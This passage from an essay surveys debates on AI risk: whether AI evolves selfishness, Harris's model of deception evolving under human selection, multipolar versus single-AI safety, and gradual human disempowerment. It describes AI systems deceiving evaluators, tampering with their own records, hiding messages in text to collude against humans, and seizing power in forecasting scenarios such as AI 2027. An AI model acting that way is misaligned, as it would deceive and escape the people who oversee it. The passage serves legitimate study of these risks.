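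- *AI is opaque.* Engineers understand aircraft and reactors, whereas they often can't explain what a neural network does. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant and animal breeders worked in the dark for most of history. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but their selection wasn't blind.

A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so the airline quickly loses business, whereas the harm from an AI system may fall on strangers or go unnoticed for years. Nuclear reactors are expensive, conspicuous and few, and they can't be downloaded as software can. The most important difference is that an unsafe aircraft doesn't make more aircraft. After a crash, regulators don't have to track down its descendants, as they might if a company lost control of a self-replicating AI system.

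### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), questions whether the thing that evolves is an AI system. In nature, whole organisms live or die, and all the ancestors of every organism alive today survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is basic to everything an animal does.

In machine learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Researchers then choose among designs, training methods and collections of data according to how well the resulting models perform. A model doesn't score better at any stage for having kept itself running. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to seek out games. Many products consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve.

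Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and protect themselves. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and to gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns. Developers can also create such behaviour through how they reward or build a system. But Drexler thinks behaviour with these origins is easier to change than an animal's drives. He adds that his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI would become a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some capable designs stay under control.

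This is a fair point about what is possible, but in a race a safe design protects people only if the rival builders choose it, and keep choosing it when a less restrained design would win. The claim about selection also applies more to training than to the period afterwards, when companies and customers keep some whole products and drop others.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so. A language model does not have to maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restore the supply. Its goals come from its users, who keep the technologies that serve them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive rather than selfish, and *sycophantic*, flattering its users and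 agreeing with them.

That is also a danger. Heylighen cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions, and some of those people developed psychosis or killed themselves. Drexler, too, mainly fears systems that become extremely good at giving people what they seem to want, as social media already does.

Both accounts explain why a chatbot doesn't resist when its owner closes the window. They are weaker against Omohundro's argument, which requires a system to have foresight and a goal, but not a metabolism or an evolutionary past. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument outside the scope of their paper. Heylighen rejects it because he thinks no physical system could work out the consequences of its actions well enough to maximise a single goal in the real world. But people can't do that either, and they can still foresee that dying would stop them from carrying out their plans.

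### Judges who can be fooled

An AI that understood how humans were selecting it might behave well until the selection was over.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular. An AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that.

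A model by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how part of it could happen. AI programs in the model design their own successors, and humans can't control what they design. Humans do control how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. So the model describes a breeder scenario. Harris then supposes that fitness has two parts:

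*fitness = reward for real usefulness + reward for deceiving the evaluators*

Each part has an upper limit, and some programs can get close to both limits at once. Every program also has at least a small fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Harris proves that under these assumptions the population's average fitness approaches the maximum. Since the maximum includes the full reward for deception, deception evolves along with usefulness.

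Suppose an honest program scores 80 points with its evaluators, and an equally useful one earns 20 more by misleading them. If each program receives computing power in proportion to its score and copies itself exactly, the ratio of deceptive to honest copies grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, deceptive copies outnumber honest ones by about 87 to one after 20 generations.

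None of the programs has to start out selfish or want anything, so the argument isn't circular. Humans keep complete control of the copying throughout, but they have no reliable way to tell which program should be copied.

In the model, deception never lowers a program's fitness. This leaves out the breeders' best defence, since real developers retrain or withdraw systems that they catch deceiving people. Honest systems could outcompete deceptive ones if developers catch most deception, but if they catch only the clumsy kind, they will be selecting for skilled deceivers. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests.

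### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 Boudry argued against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in their own journal, in a commentary called *Domesticated, not feral*. It condensed a longer essay that went through their examples. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves and the more successful ones are more likely to have offspring. Müller and colleagues thought such methods were moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that success meant doing well on programming tests that humans had picked. He also disputed the warning that breeding for intelligence would make AI harder to control. Programmers have bred chess computers for intelligence for decades, he argued, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

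The chess example supports Boudry's claim that ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. It offers little evidence about what would happen if the wish came from somewhere else, because programming skill, unlike chess skill, is useful for breaking out of a computer network.

In a reply published alongside the commentary, Müller and colleagues argued that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, without waiting for certainty, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. They stressed that breeders see only outward behaviour, and noted that a system often becomes less controllable as it becomes more useful. Deception, they argued, gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolves or, as Boudry had proposed, emerges from training, and this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with inherited variation.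 They also cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves, acknowledging that evolution hadn't produced this ability but arguing that the ability makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry replied later that month in *What Does AI Want?*, objecting that applying the precautionary principle means weighing the harm a technology might do but not the benefits lost by forgoing it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks might deserve an exception. This is a significant concession, because those are the risks that Müller and colleagues have in mind.

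Boudry repeated that breeders had always selected for outward behaviour and had managed anyway. This is true, but their mistakes did limited harm. A badly bred dog bites a few people before somebody stops it, whereas a company may run the same flawed model on a million machines, where even a very rare failure could happen every few minutes.

In biology, a deceiver benefits from deceiving. A moth doesn't know that it has misleading wing markings, but they help its genes spread. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. On this view, the model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

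This is in tension with the claim, made by both Drexler and Heylighen, that people select AI for pleasing them. If developers train the next model on users' approval, or keep the version that users prefer, then a model that misleads people in ways they like does leave more descendants. The feedback may be weak, and developers can work against it, but it is the sort of loop Boudry believes is missing, and it can operate while humans firmly control the copying.

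### When the breeders are rivals

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time and money would be a grave danger. After many generations, they expect, such systems would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he finds it plausible that some will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody wants them to.

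The dispute is about whether humans will keep control of the copying, especially while competing with one another. Boudry is fairly relaxed about having many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, and thousands of them made their own choices, often without much thought. He argues that because different breeders want different things, their efforts are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

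Rival breeders may still want some of the same traits. A bank, an army and a criminal gang would use AI for very different purposes, but each might prefer an agent that keeps working when an opponent tries to stop it. With many breeders, the least careful one also matters most. If, to use invented figures, fifty groups each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of letting a self-copying system escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be about 64 percent. A level of care that is adequate for a single laboratory may therefore be too low when fifty are doing the same work.

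Boudry and Friederich add that losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily lead to blind selection. Highly intelligent systems would probably plan their own successors, perhaps with more foresight than any human breeder. This may be a sound reason to doubt that AI would evolve an animal's ruthlessness, but it offers little reassurance about human influence, since AI systems would have replaced humans as the breeders.

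If some systems did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. The contest between computer viruses and antivirus software has gone on for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that our ancestors were an exception, since they hunted several large animals to extinction. But those animals had no clever allies, he replies, whereas we would have domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

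Parasites usually spare the hosts they need, but a feral AI might not need people if it could find computers and power without their help. AI systems built to hunt feral ones would have to be about as capable as their targets and good at breaking into computers, yet perfectly obedient. Governments racing one another would also have to let each other's hunters into their networks.

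## The view that several rival AI systems are safer for humans than one

Boudry's proposal to send domesticated AI systems after feral ones assumes more generally that some AI systems can protect people from others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this idea even to superintelligence. They assume that the most capable systems will seek power, improve themselves and eventually become superintelligent, but they still think people would probably be safer with many such systems than with one. Their reasoning is familiar from international politics, where countries may join forces against one that tries to dominate them.

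### The trouble with having only one

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on secure AI, argues that a single dominant AI could go badly wrong without ever rebelling. If the world relies on one system, one accident can affect everyone, and thieves and blackmailers know exactly what to attack. The organisation in charge could lock in its own values permanently. Ruthless people would fight hardest for its top jobs and would often get them. The organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a field of competitors would, making it easier for the AI to deceive its owners.

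*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a single system would have absolute power over humanity, so its controllers would be strongly tempted to abuse it. Aligning the system better with its owner doesn't help, because a perfectly obedient AI would also serve a dictator.

Even a failed attempt to build such a system could be disastrous. If a nuclear-armed state believed that a rival was months away from an AI that would leave everyone else powerless, it might attack while it still could, whether or not the project was close to succeeding. A government that expects to finish second and still have a capable AI of its own has less reason to attack.

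The Foresight essay also lists dangers of having many powerful systems. More people could make biological weapons or break into vital computer networks, and somebody might always be attempting a takeover. Societies could get stuck in *multipolar traps*, where each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. The essay calls for more work on how to make such a world safe, but does not conclude that many systems are safer.

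### How rivalry could protect people

Wu (2022) examines the cases in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* and concludes that people do better with several systems than with one in every one of them.

Even if none of the systems cares about people, one might still stop another from wiping us out, because our extinction would help its rival more than itself. While the AI systems were busy with each other, people might quietly regain some strength. Wu compares this to a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

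If the systems mean well, the danger is a misunderstanding. An AI asked to make people happy might decide to drug everybody. Nobody could stop it if it ruled alone. If there were other systems, they could step in, especially if people and AI systems had agreed in advance on rules that limit what any one system may do. If some systems are friendly and others are not, people can join the friendly ones.

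The least reassuring case is the one in which the systems don't care about humans. A system that blocks our extermination to spite a competitor has no reason to let us decide anything, and it may stop protecting us when the competition changes. People could also die in fighting between the systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be the better choice.

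They also argue that people could keep some influence even if most of the systems were not aligned, much as small states do by joining coalitions. A small partner matters most when the large ones are evenly matched. If two blocs of AI systems controlled 48 and 47 percent of the world's computing power and humans controlled the other 5 percent, whichever bloc won the humans over would have a majority, so both would have a reason to make them a good offer. If the blocs had 60 and 35 percent, the larger one could ignore humans and the smaller one couldn't win even with their help. The comparison also requires people to keep controlling something that AI systems want, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this kind of leverage will disappear as AI becomes more capable.

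### Ten chances instead of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their view with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If there is only one system, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems will be aligned, and these can advocate for people.

The same arithmetic works for small numbers. If there are ten systems and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. So there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned. But it matters a great deal how many aligned systems people need:

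| What people need in order to be safe | One system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned system | 10% | 65% |
| A majority of aligned systems | 10% | 0.015% |
| Every system aligned | 10% | 0.00000001% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the top row and the others, because one aligned system among ten could help people and still lose. Ten systems are safer than one if people have more than about a 15 percent chance of coming through safely when at least one of the ten is aligned, since 15 percent of 65 percent is roughly the 10 percent chance that a single system offers. That threshold is low, and the calculation ignores any chance that people would survive among ten misaligned systems.

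Having several rival systems looks less safe when one bad system can do irreparable harm. If a misaligned AI could start a pandemic faster than nine aligned ones could make a vaccine, people would need every system to be aligned. Each extra system would then add risk, even if developers had become good at alignment. If each system had an independent 90 percent chance of being aligned, ten systems would all be aligned only about 35 percent of the time. But if defence is about as easy as attack, the aligned majority could contain a rogue system much as a police force contains criminals.

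Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. AI companies train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire each other's researchers, so a flaw in one company's system may well be in the others too. If the ten systems came from three lineages, and the systems in each lineage were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of at least one aligned system would fall from 65 to 27 percent. If all ten relied on a single method that worked for all of them or for none, the chance would be 10 percent, the same as for one system.

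Having many systems also lets people learn from the ones that fail, an advantage the sum leaves out. If the first powerful AI takes over the world, nobody can correct the mistake, but if rival systems hold it in check, developers can study what went wrong before they build the next. Correlated flaws would make this more useful, because once a fault showed up in one system, everybody would know to look for it in the rest.

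### Whether a balance of power would last

All of this assumes that several systems survive for long enough to check each other. The first very powerful AI would have a reason to disable the others before they could interfere with its plans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long its rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

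*attack time < lag + defence time*

The rival starts late, so it has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack. If the rival is 60 days behind, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes about 30 days, the leader wins about 0.3 percent of the time. The formula does not depend on how fast AI systems grow powerful, provided the speed is the same for both.

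Nobody knows the real values, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attack would be quicker than defence, partly because of how computer security works. If a program has a hundred weaknesses, and the attacker and defender have each had time to find only one, they have probably found different ones and the attack will succeed. A defender with time to find nearly all of them is much safer, so the balance may shift towards defence as both sides spend more.

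Wu is more confident that the leader would fail. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test a bomb until 1945, and even then its lead over the Soviet Union was too small for it to dominate the world. Rivals can use such delays to catch up, and resisting domination is usually easier than achieving it.

The formula covers one attacker and one defender, so it leaves out alliances. An AI with 30 percent of the world's computing power might beat any one of seven rivals with 10 percent each and still lose to four of them together. A small lead is not enough to defeat the rivals if they can see the danger coming and trust each other enough to act together.

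One benefit of a close race is that when several groups are only weeks apart, none has much time to turn a lead into permanent control. Good computer security helps too, by making it harder for a misaligned AI to take over its rivals, but it also makes it harder for an aligned AI to disable a dangerous one.

### A bargain that leaves humans out

A lasting balance among AI systems could still be a disaster for people if humans have no share of the power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that an existential catastrophe could come from many systems of similar ability that compete and cooperate in complicated ways.

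Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues against the hope that people could play rival AI systems off against each other. That hope rests on the fact that systems with different goals have no loyalty to one another. Ruthenis replies that the powerful often exploit the weak together without any loyalty, as oligarchs do when they hate and fear each other but still live off the same population.

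Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about two industrial nations, old enemies, that arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and to lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it seriously. But its envoys meet the enemy's envoys far more often than they meet him, and they understand each other much better. They hint at his offer to win small concessions. The enemy guesses his plan and makes a counter-offer that he couldn't match. The two nations then divide the territory between them.

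The tribe in the story loses because it rarely takes part in the negotiations, even though nobody dislikes it. Ruthenis expects AI systems to negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than they could with us, so every round of talks would give them another chance to improve their own terms by worsening ours.

One reader of Ruthenis's essay replied that the history of colonisation is mostly colonisers fighting each other, and that the colonised peoples' choice of side mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off. Rivalry between colonisers seems to have helped some colonised peoples fare better than others, but rarely to have left them in control of their own future.

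The same reader objected that Ruthenis assumes every system to be completely misaligned. If some are partly aligned, they share a concern for humanity and could form an alliance around it, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The misaligned systems might then form their own alliance. This objection is central to the disagreement because an AI that cares about people can follow the negotiations and speak for humans. The calculation gives a 35 percent chance that no such AI exists among ten independent systems, and a 73 percent chance with three lineages.

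### What the bargain would require

AI systems could ally against humans only if they could communicate, trust each other's promises and offer each other something valuable. People may be able to interfere with all three.

Two AI systems that exchange ordinary text could hide messages in it, for instance in slightly odd phrasing that no human would notice. Superintelligent systems might not even need messages, according to Ruthenis, who expects systems to reason more and more alike as they improve. Each could then work out what the others would do, just as two suspects who know each other well may give the police the same alibi without rehearsing it. This is easy to believe of two copies of one model but more speculative for systems trained by different companies. If Ruthenis is right, shared training methods would make it easier for the systems to cooperate, as well as more likely that they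 are all misaligned.

Another reader of the essay doubted that collusion would get this far, because engineers don't normally give software the time or memory for it. A model might check an intensive care patient's treatment plan, lose all record of the task, and milliseconds later assess whether a building is sound. It would have no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching, which should make conspiracies much harder. But many customers want agents that remember their work and pursue a project for weeks, and a company that withheld these features would lose some business.

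Rival AI systems may never start cooperating, because neither can make a credible commitment to the other. Each has an incentive to cooperate only until it is strong enough to win alone, and each can predict that the other would then betray it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggested in 2014 that AI systems might negotiate a common goal, though in order to protect the people they served. In Ruthenis's darker version, the systems could jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, and hand everything over to it once humans are out of the way.

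To build a successor with agreed goals, rival AI systems would have to solve the alignment problem themselves, since each would need proof that the successor had those goals. Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to manage it. Earlier systems might not, so there could be a period in which AI systems are dangerous but can't yet make binding promises to each other. People would have their best chance of playing them off against each other then.

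An AI is a useful ally only if it has something to trade, such as control of data centres, money, weapons or access to secrets. People can try to prevent it from getting these. The Foresight essay gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each component reach only what it needs for its job, so an intruder who takes over one component gains very little else. Autonomous machines that ran on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge set by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

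People could also offer a reward to any AI that exposes a conspiracy, but they might have to offer more than the conspirators do. Ruthenis compares an offer of two extra paperclips for good work today with another AI's promise of a star system. The AI would also have to believe that it would receive the reward, so humans would need to make credible commitments too.

People would need to look for alliances between AI systems before they form. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could cost humanity its power, and that a war between them could make the world unsurvivable. It recommends research into identifying the relationships between AI systems, many of which may be too complicated to classify as war or peace. An institution that tests each of its systems separately could easily miss a danger that arises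 only when they interact.

### Deals between American and Chinese systems

The best-known story of such a bargain is in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the ending where the race continues, America's most capable AI, Agent-5, and China's, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned and want somewhat different things. In 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent-2 makes the same case about America in Beijing, and both countries rush to put AI in charge of their defences.

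In 2029 the two systems propose ending the arms race by having both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants America and China to flourish. The replacement happens gradually, to discourage cheating. A side that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight the new AI on 30 percent of its own machines, as well as everything the other side had. The deal is a compromise between the two AI systems only. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival, so the balance of power gives way to rule by a single AI without a battle.

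AI 2027 also has an ending in which the American developers slow down and align their AI with a small committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese AI is still misaligned but weaker, so the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. In this ending, humans benefit from a bargain between AI systems because the stronger system works for some humans.

In January 2026 several companies were competing closely for the lead in AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which that competition continues and rivalry helps expose a dangerous system, though less clearly than one might hope. The American government orders two rival systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other. Elara-3, which is honest, becomes convinced that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has tampered with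 its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

By then, a copy of Agent-4 has reached China and allied with the leading Chinese AI. The two systems merge their work so closely that neither could seize power without the other, which solves their problem of trust for a while. They gain control of weapons in several countries, then offer Elara-3 a deal in which the Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the Earth and gets the remaining quarter of space on behalf of America and its allies.

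People do far better in this ending than in the one with Agent-5, because one of the three negotiating systems, Elara-3, is on their side. But the same qualities that let people trust an aligned AI may make it a poor negotiator. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it cares about the people who would die and doesn't want to risk losing everything. The other two systems exploit this, and Elara-3 gets less than its strength would justify.

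These stories show that such deals are conceivable, not that they are likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the 2026 scenario "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The scenario also ends with the AI systems designing a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their deal. Its main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, but the author wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

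### Attacks that come too early

Some writers on these risks expect AI systems to fight before they can make any such deal. If one system wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples, each threatens everything the other cares about. Even an updated version of the same system may be an enemy if the update changed its goals. A system can't wait forever, because new rivals keep appearing.

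A simple model shows when an AI would attack. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today, and that chance doubles every year. It must then defeat the other AI systems in a contest that every system is equally likely to win. If the number of systems grows by half each year, the AI's overall chance rises from 1 percent now to 1.3 percent next year and almost 7 percent in the seventh year, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, the overall chance falls to 0.67 percent next year, so the AI should attack now, although it will almost certainly fail.

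In such a world, a stream of clumsy attacks and sabotage would give people plenty of warning. AI systems might report each other to win human trust, or help people stop whichever system was closest to winning. This scenario depends on the systems having goals that leave no room for compromise. Two systems that could each be satisfied with half the universe would have a reason to bargain instead, as Ruthenis expects.

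Weak attacks could also add up. If fifty systems each attacked once, with an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 percent. But if people learned enough from every failure to halve the next attacker's chance, the overall chance would stay below 2 percent, however many systems attacked.

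## The view that humans can lose influence without a hostile AI

Some researchers think rivalry could strip people of influence even if no AI system attacked people in pursuit of goals its owners never intended. Each owner would get roughly what they asked for from their own AI, but humanity as a whole would have less and less say.

### Critch's automated economy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, makes the case with a story that starts from ordinary business software:

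1. Rival technology companies sell "management assistants", AI tools that study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Soon the tools manage staff directly, and some replace chief executives.
2. Companies that keep humans in most decisions react more slowly and fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The most automated companies make deals fastest with each other. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade among themselves. With robots doing the physical work, they can eventually manage without any outside company.
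4. Human-run banks are too slow for this network, so it switches to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to audit.
5. People do well for a while. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, and the human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Nobody can prove harm in court, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off. Even company directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.
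6. Once the companies no longer need to please people, less of what they do benefits people. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, until humans die out.

Nobody in the story decides to kill anyone. Critch then retells it with changes, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind.

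Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning a chain of events that tends to reach the same result even if somebody interrupts it, and no matter who carries out which step. An example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. In the same way, shutting down one company's AI might achieve little because a competitor would take its place, so people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

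Critics objected that the story does contain misaligned AI, because the companies' real objectives lie in opaque neural networks trained for productive business. They argued that an AI chief executive truly loyal to its shareholders could invest as aggressively as any rival and then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and that it would warn them if things were going wrong.

Critch replied that the directors themselves would tell the AI to stop checking with them. Meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have already cut theirs. The AI warns that it will make more choices the directors dislike, but they tell it to go ahead, and it obeys. Every board would prefer that all boards keep their meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

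The story explains well how people could stop understanding what their own companies do. The extinction at the end is less convincing, because directors who were running out of air would have a strong reason to order the factories to stop. In the story, nobody can stop the factories by then, because they are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. That requires either AI systems that no longer obey or owners who waited far too long to act. People lose their influence much earlier in the story, without either of these conditions.

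### Why economies and states serve people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of the argument. Economies, states and cultures serve humans mostly because humans are very useful to them. When human thinking is no longer useful, we should expect them to serve us less well. Kulveit briefly summarizes this argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025).

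Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, those wages disappear. A growing share of spending then comes from the owners of AI and from automated companies buying from each other, so companies make what those buyers want instead.

States need taxes from people's work, soldiers who will fight and officials who will carry out orders. This gives people some leverage even where they have no vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators have to rely on other people, and that this would change if AI loyal to the dictator could perform the state's key functions. For example, soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with obedient weapons would remove that check.

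Culture has also depended on people. A way of life that left its followers starving tended to die out with them, but this limit would weaken if AI systems could produce and spread ideas without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, describes a milder possibility in which teams of humans and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI had distorted its human partners' judgement or values. A growing share of important work would then reflect the distortion.

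When people lose influence in the economy, they can also lose influence over the state. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 percent of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce then costs the government 30 percent of its revenue while it lasts, so ministers have a strong reason to settle. If AI takes over most work and wage taxes supply only 4 percent, a strike by half the remaining workers costs 2 percent, and ministers have much less reason to settle.

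The loss of influence can then spread back to the economy. A government that gets its money from AI companies has a reason to write tax and labour laws that suit them, and those laws speed up automation. The companies can also pay for media that present these changes as progress, which makes voters less likely to object.

Some governments already depend on revenue that doesn't come from their citizens' work, mainly oil revenue. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hypothesis of an "intelligence curse", in which every industry becomes like an oil field and anyone with enough capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers.

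The comparison with oil is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on jobs and services. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote their rulers out. Norway also has a great deal of oil but remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive, at least for some decades, after a government stops depending on its citizens' work.

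People can rely on AI without permanently losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that relies on an automated water system still controls it if engineers can change how it works and residents can replace the people in charge.

### When a rival has to drop human approval

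Both accounts assume that competition forces people out of decisions. Whether it does depends on what a human decision costs.

Suppose two firms use AI to improve the same product, and the AI needs one hour to design and test a change. The careful firm then waits four hours for an engineer to approve it, while its rival doesn't wait. In five hours, the careful firm makes one change and its rival makes five. Earlier, when the AI took 100 hours to produce a change, the same four-hour wait added only 4 percent to the time.

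The wait now takes up 80 percent of the careful firm's time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from the AI company Anthropic, where sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. The paper explains the pressure to automate further with Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining slow parts take up more of the total time. The more steps a company automates, the more it can gain by automating the next one.

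The careful firm has to drop the approval step if speed decides who gets the business, for example because buyers always take the newest version. In other circumstances it can keep a human involved:

- *Customers don't notice the delay.* If the factory can change its production line only once a month, four hours make almost no difference.
- *Only a few decisions need approval.* If the firm sends one change in a hundred to the engineer, the average time per change falls from 5 hours to 1.04. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fitting oversight to the stakes in this way, with individual approval for high-value decisions and monitoring for routine ones.
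- *The law binds both firms.* Neither then gains an advantage by skipping the step, provided that inspectors can detect cheating.
- *Mistakes cost the firm more than waiting does.*

In the last case, suppose each wait for the engineer's approval costs the firm $2,000 in lost sales, and the engineer catches a disastrous flaw in one change out of a thousand. If the flaw would do $10 million of damage, approval prevents an average of $10,000 of damage per change, which is far more than the wait costs. But if the firm would pay for only $1 million of the damage and strangers would bear the rest, approval saves the firm only $1,000 per change, so the firm does better by dropping it, even without a rival. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would give it a reason to keep the approval step.

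The same distinctions apply to armies. An army that needs hours to approve an interception can't stop a missile that will arrive in ten minutes, so it has to let a machine fire under rules that people set in advance. But an offensive that takes weeks to prepare can wait a few hours for a general's decision, and a country whose forces would survive a surprise attack doesn't have to retaliate within minutes. An arms race could therefore leave many decisions to people, though speed often matters most in a crisis, when a wrong decision does the most harm.

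People may also keep the job of approving decisions without having any real influence over them. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their AI detects an attack. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, officers read the AI's reports and have orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the officers see only the AI's reports and have no other instructions.

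*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. People who rely on automation for a long time also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. The careful firm could therefore keep its engineer, accept the four-hour delay and still get very little protection.

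People at the leading AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate these decisions to AI too.

### Owners and everyone else

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit's argument, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if AI does all the work and nobody earns wages, humans still own the companies and machines, and they could use AI to invest their income. If AI systems themselves earned wages, competition among huge numbers of them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

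The critique also argues that the people at the top would be unlikely to let themselves lose power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and if developers had solved alignment, these people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. They should be able to agree on a way to stop. Its guess is therefore that, if alignment is solved, a future in which every human loses influence is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

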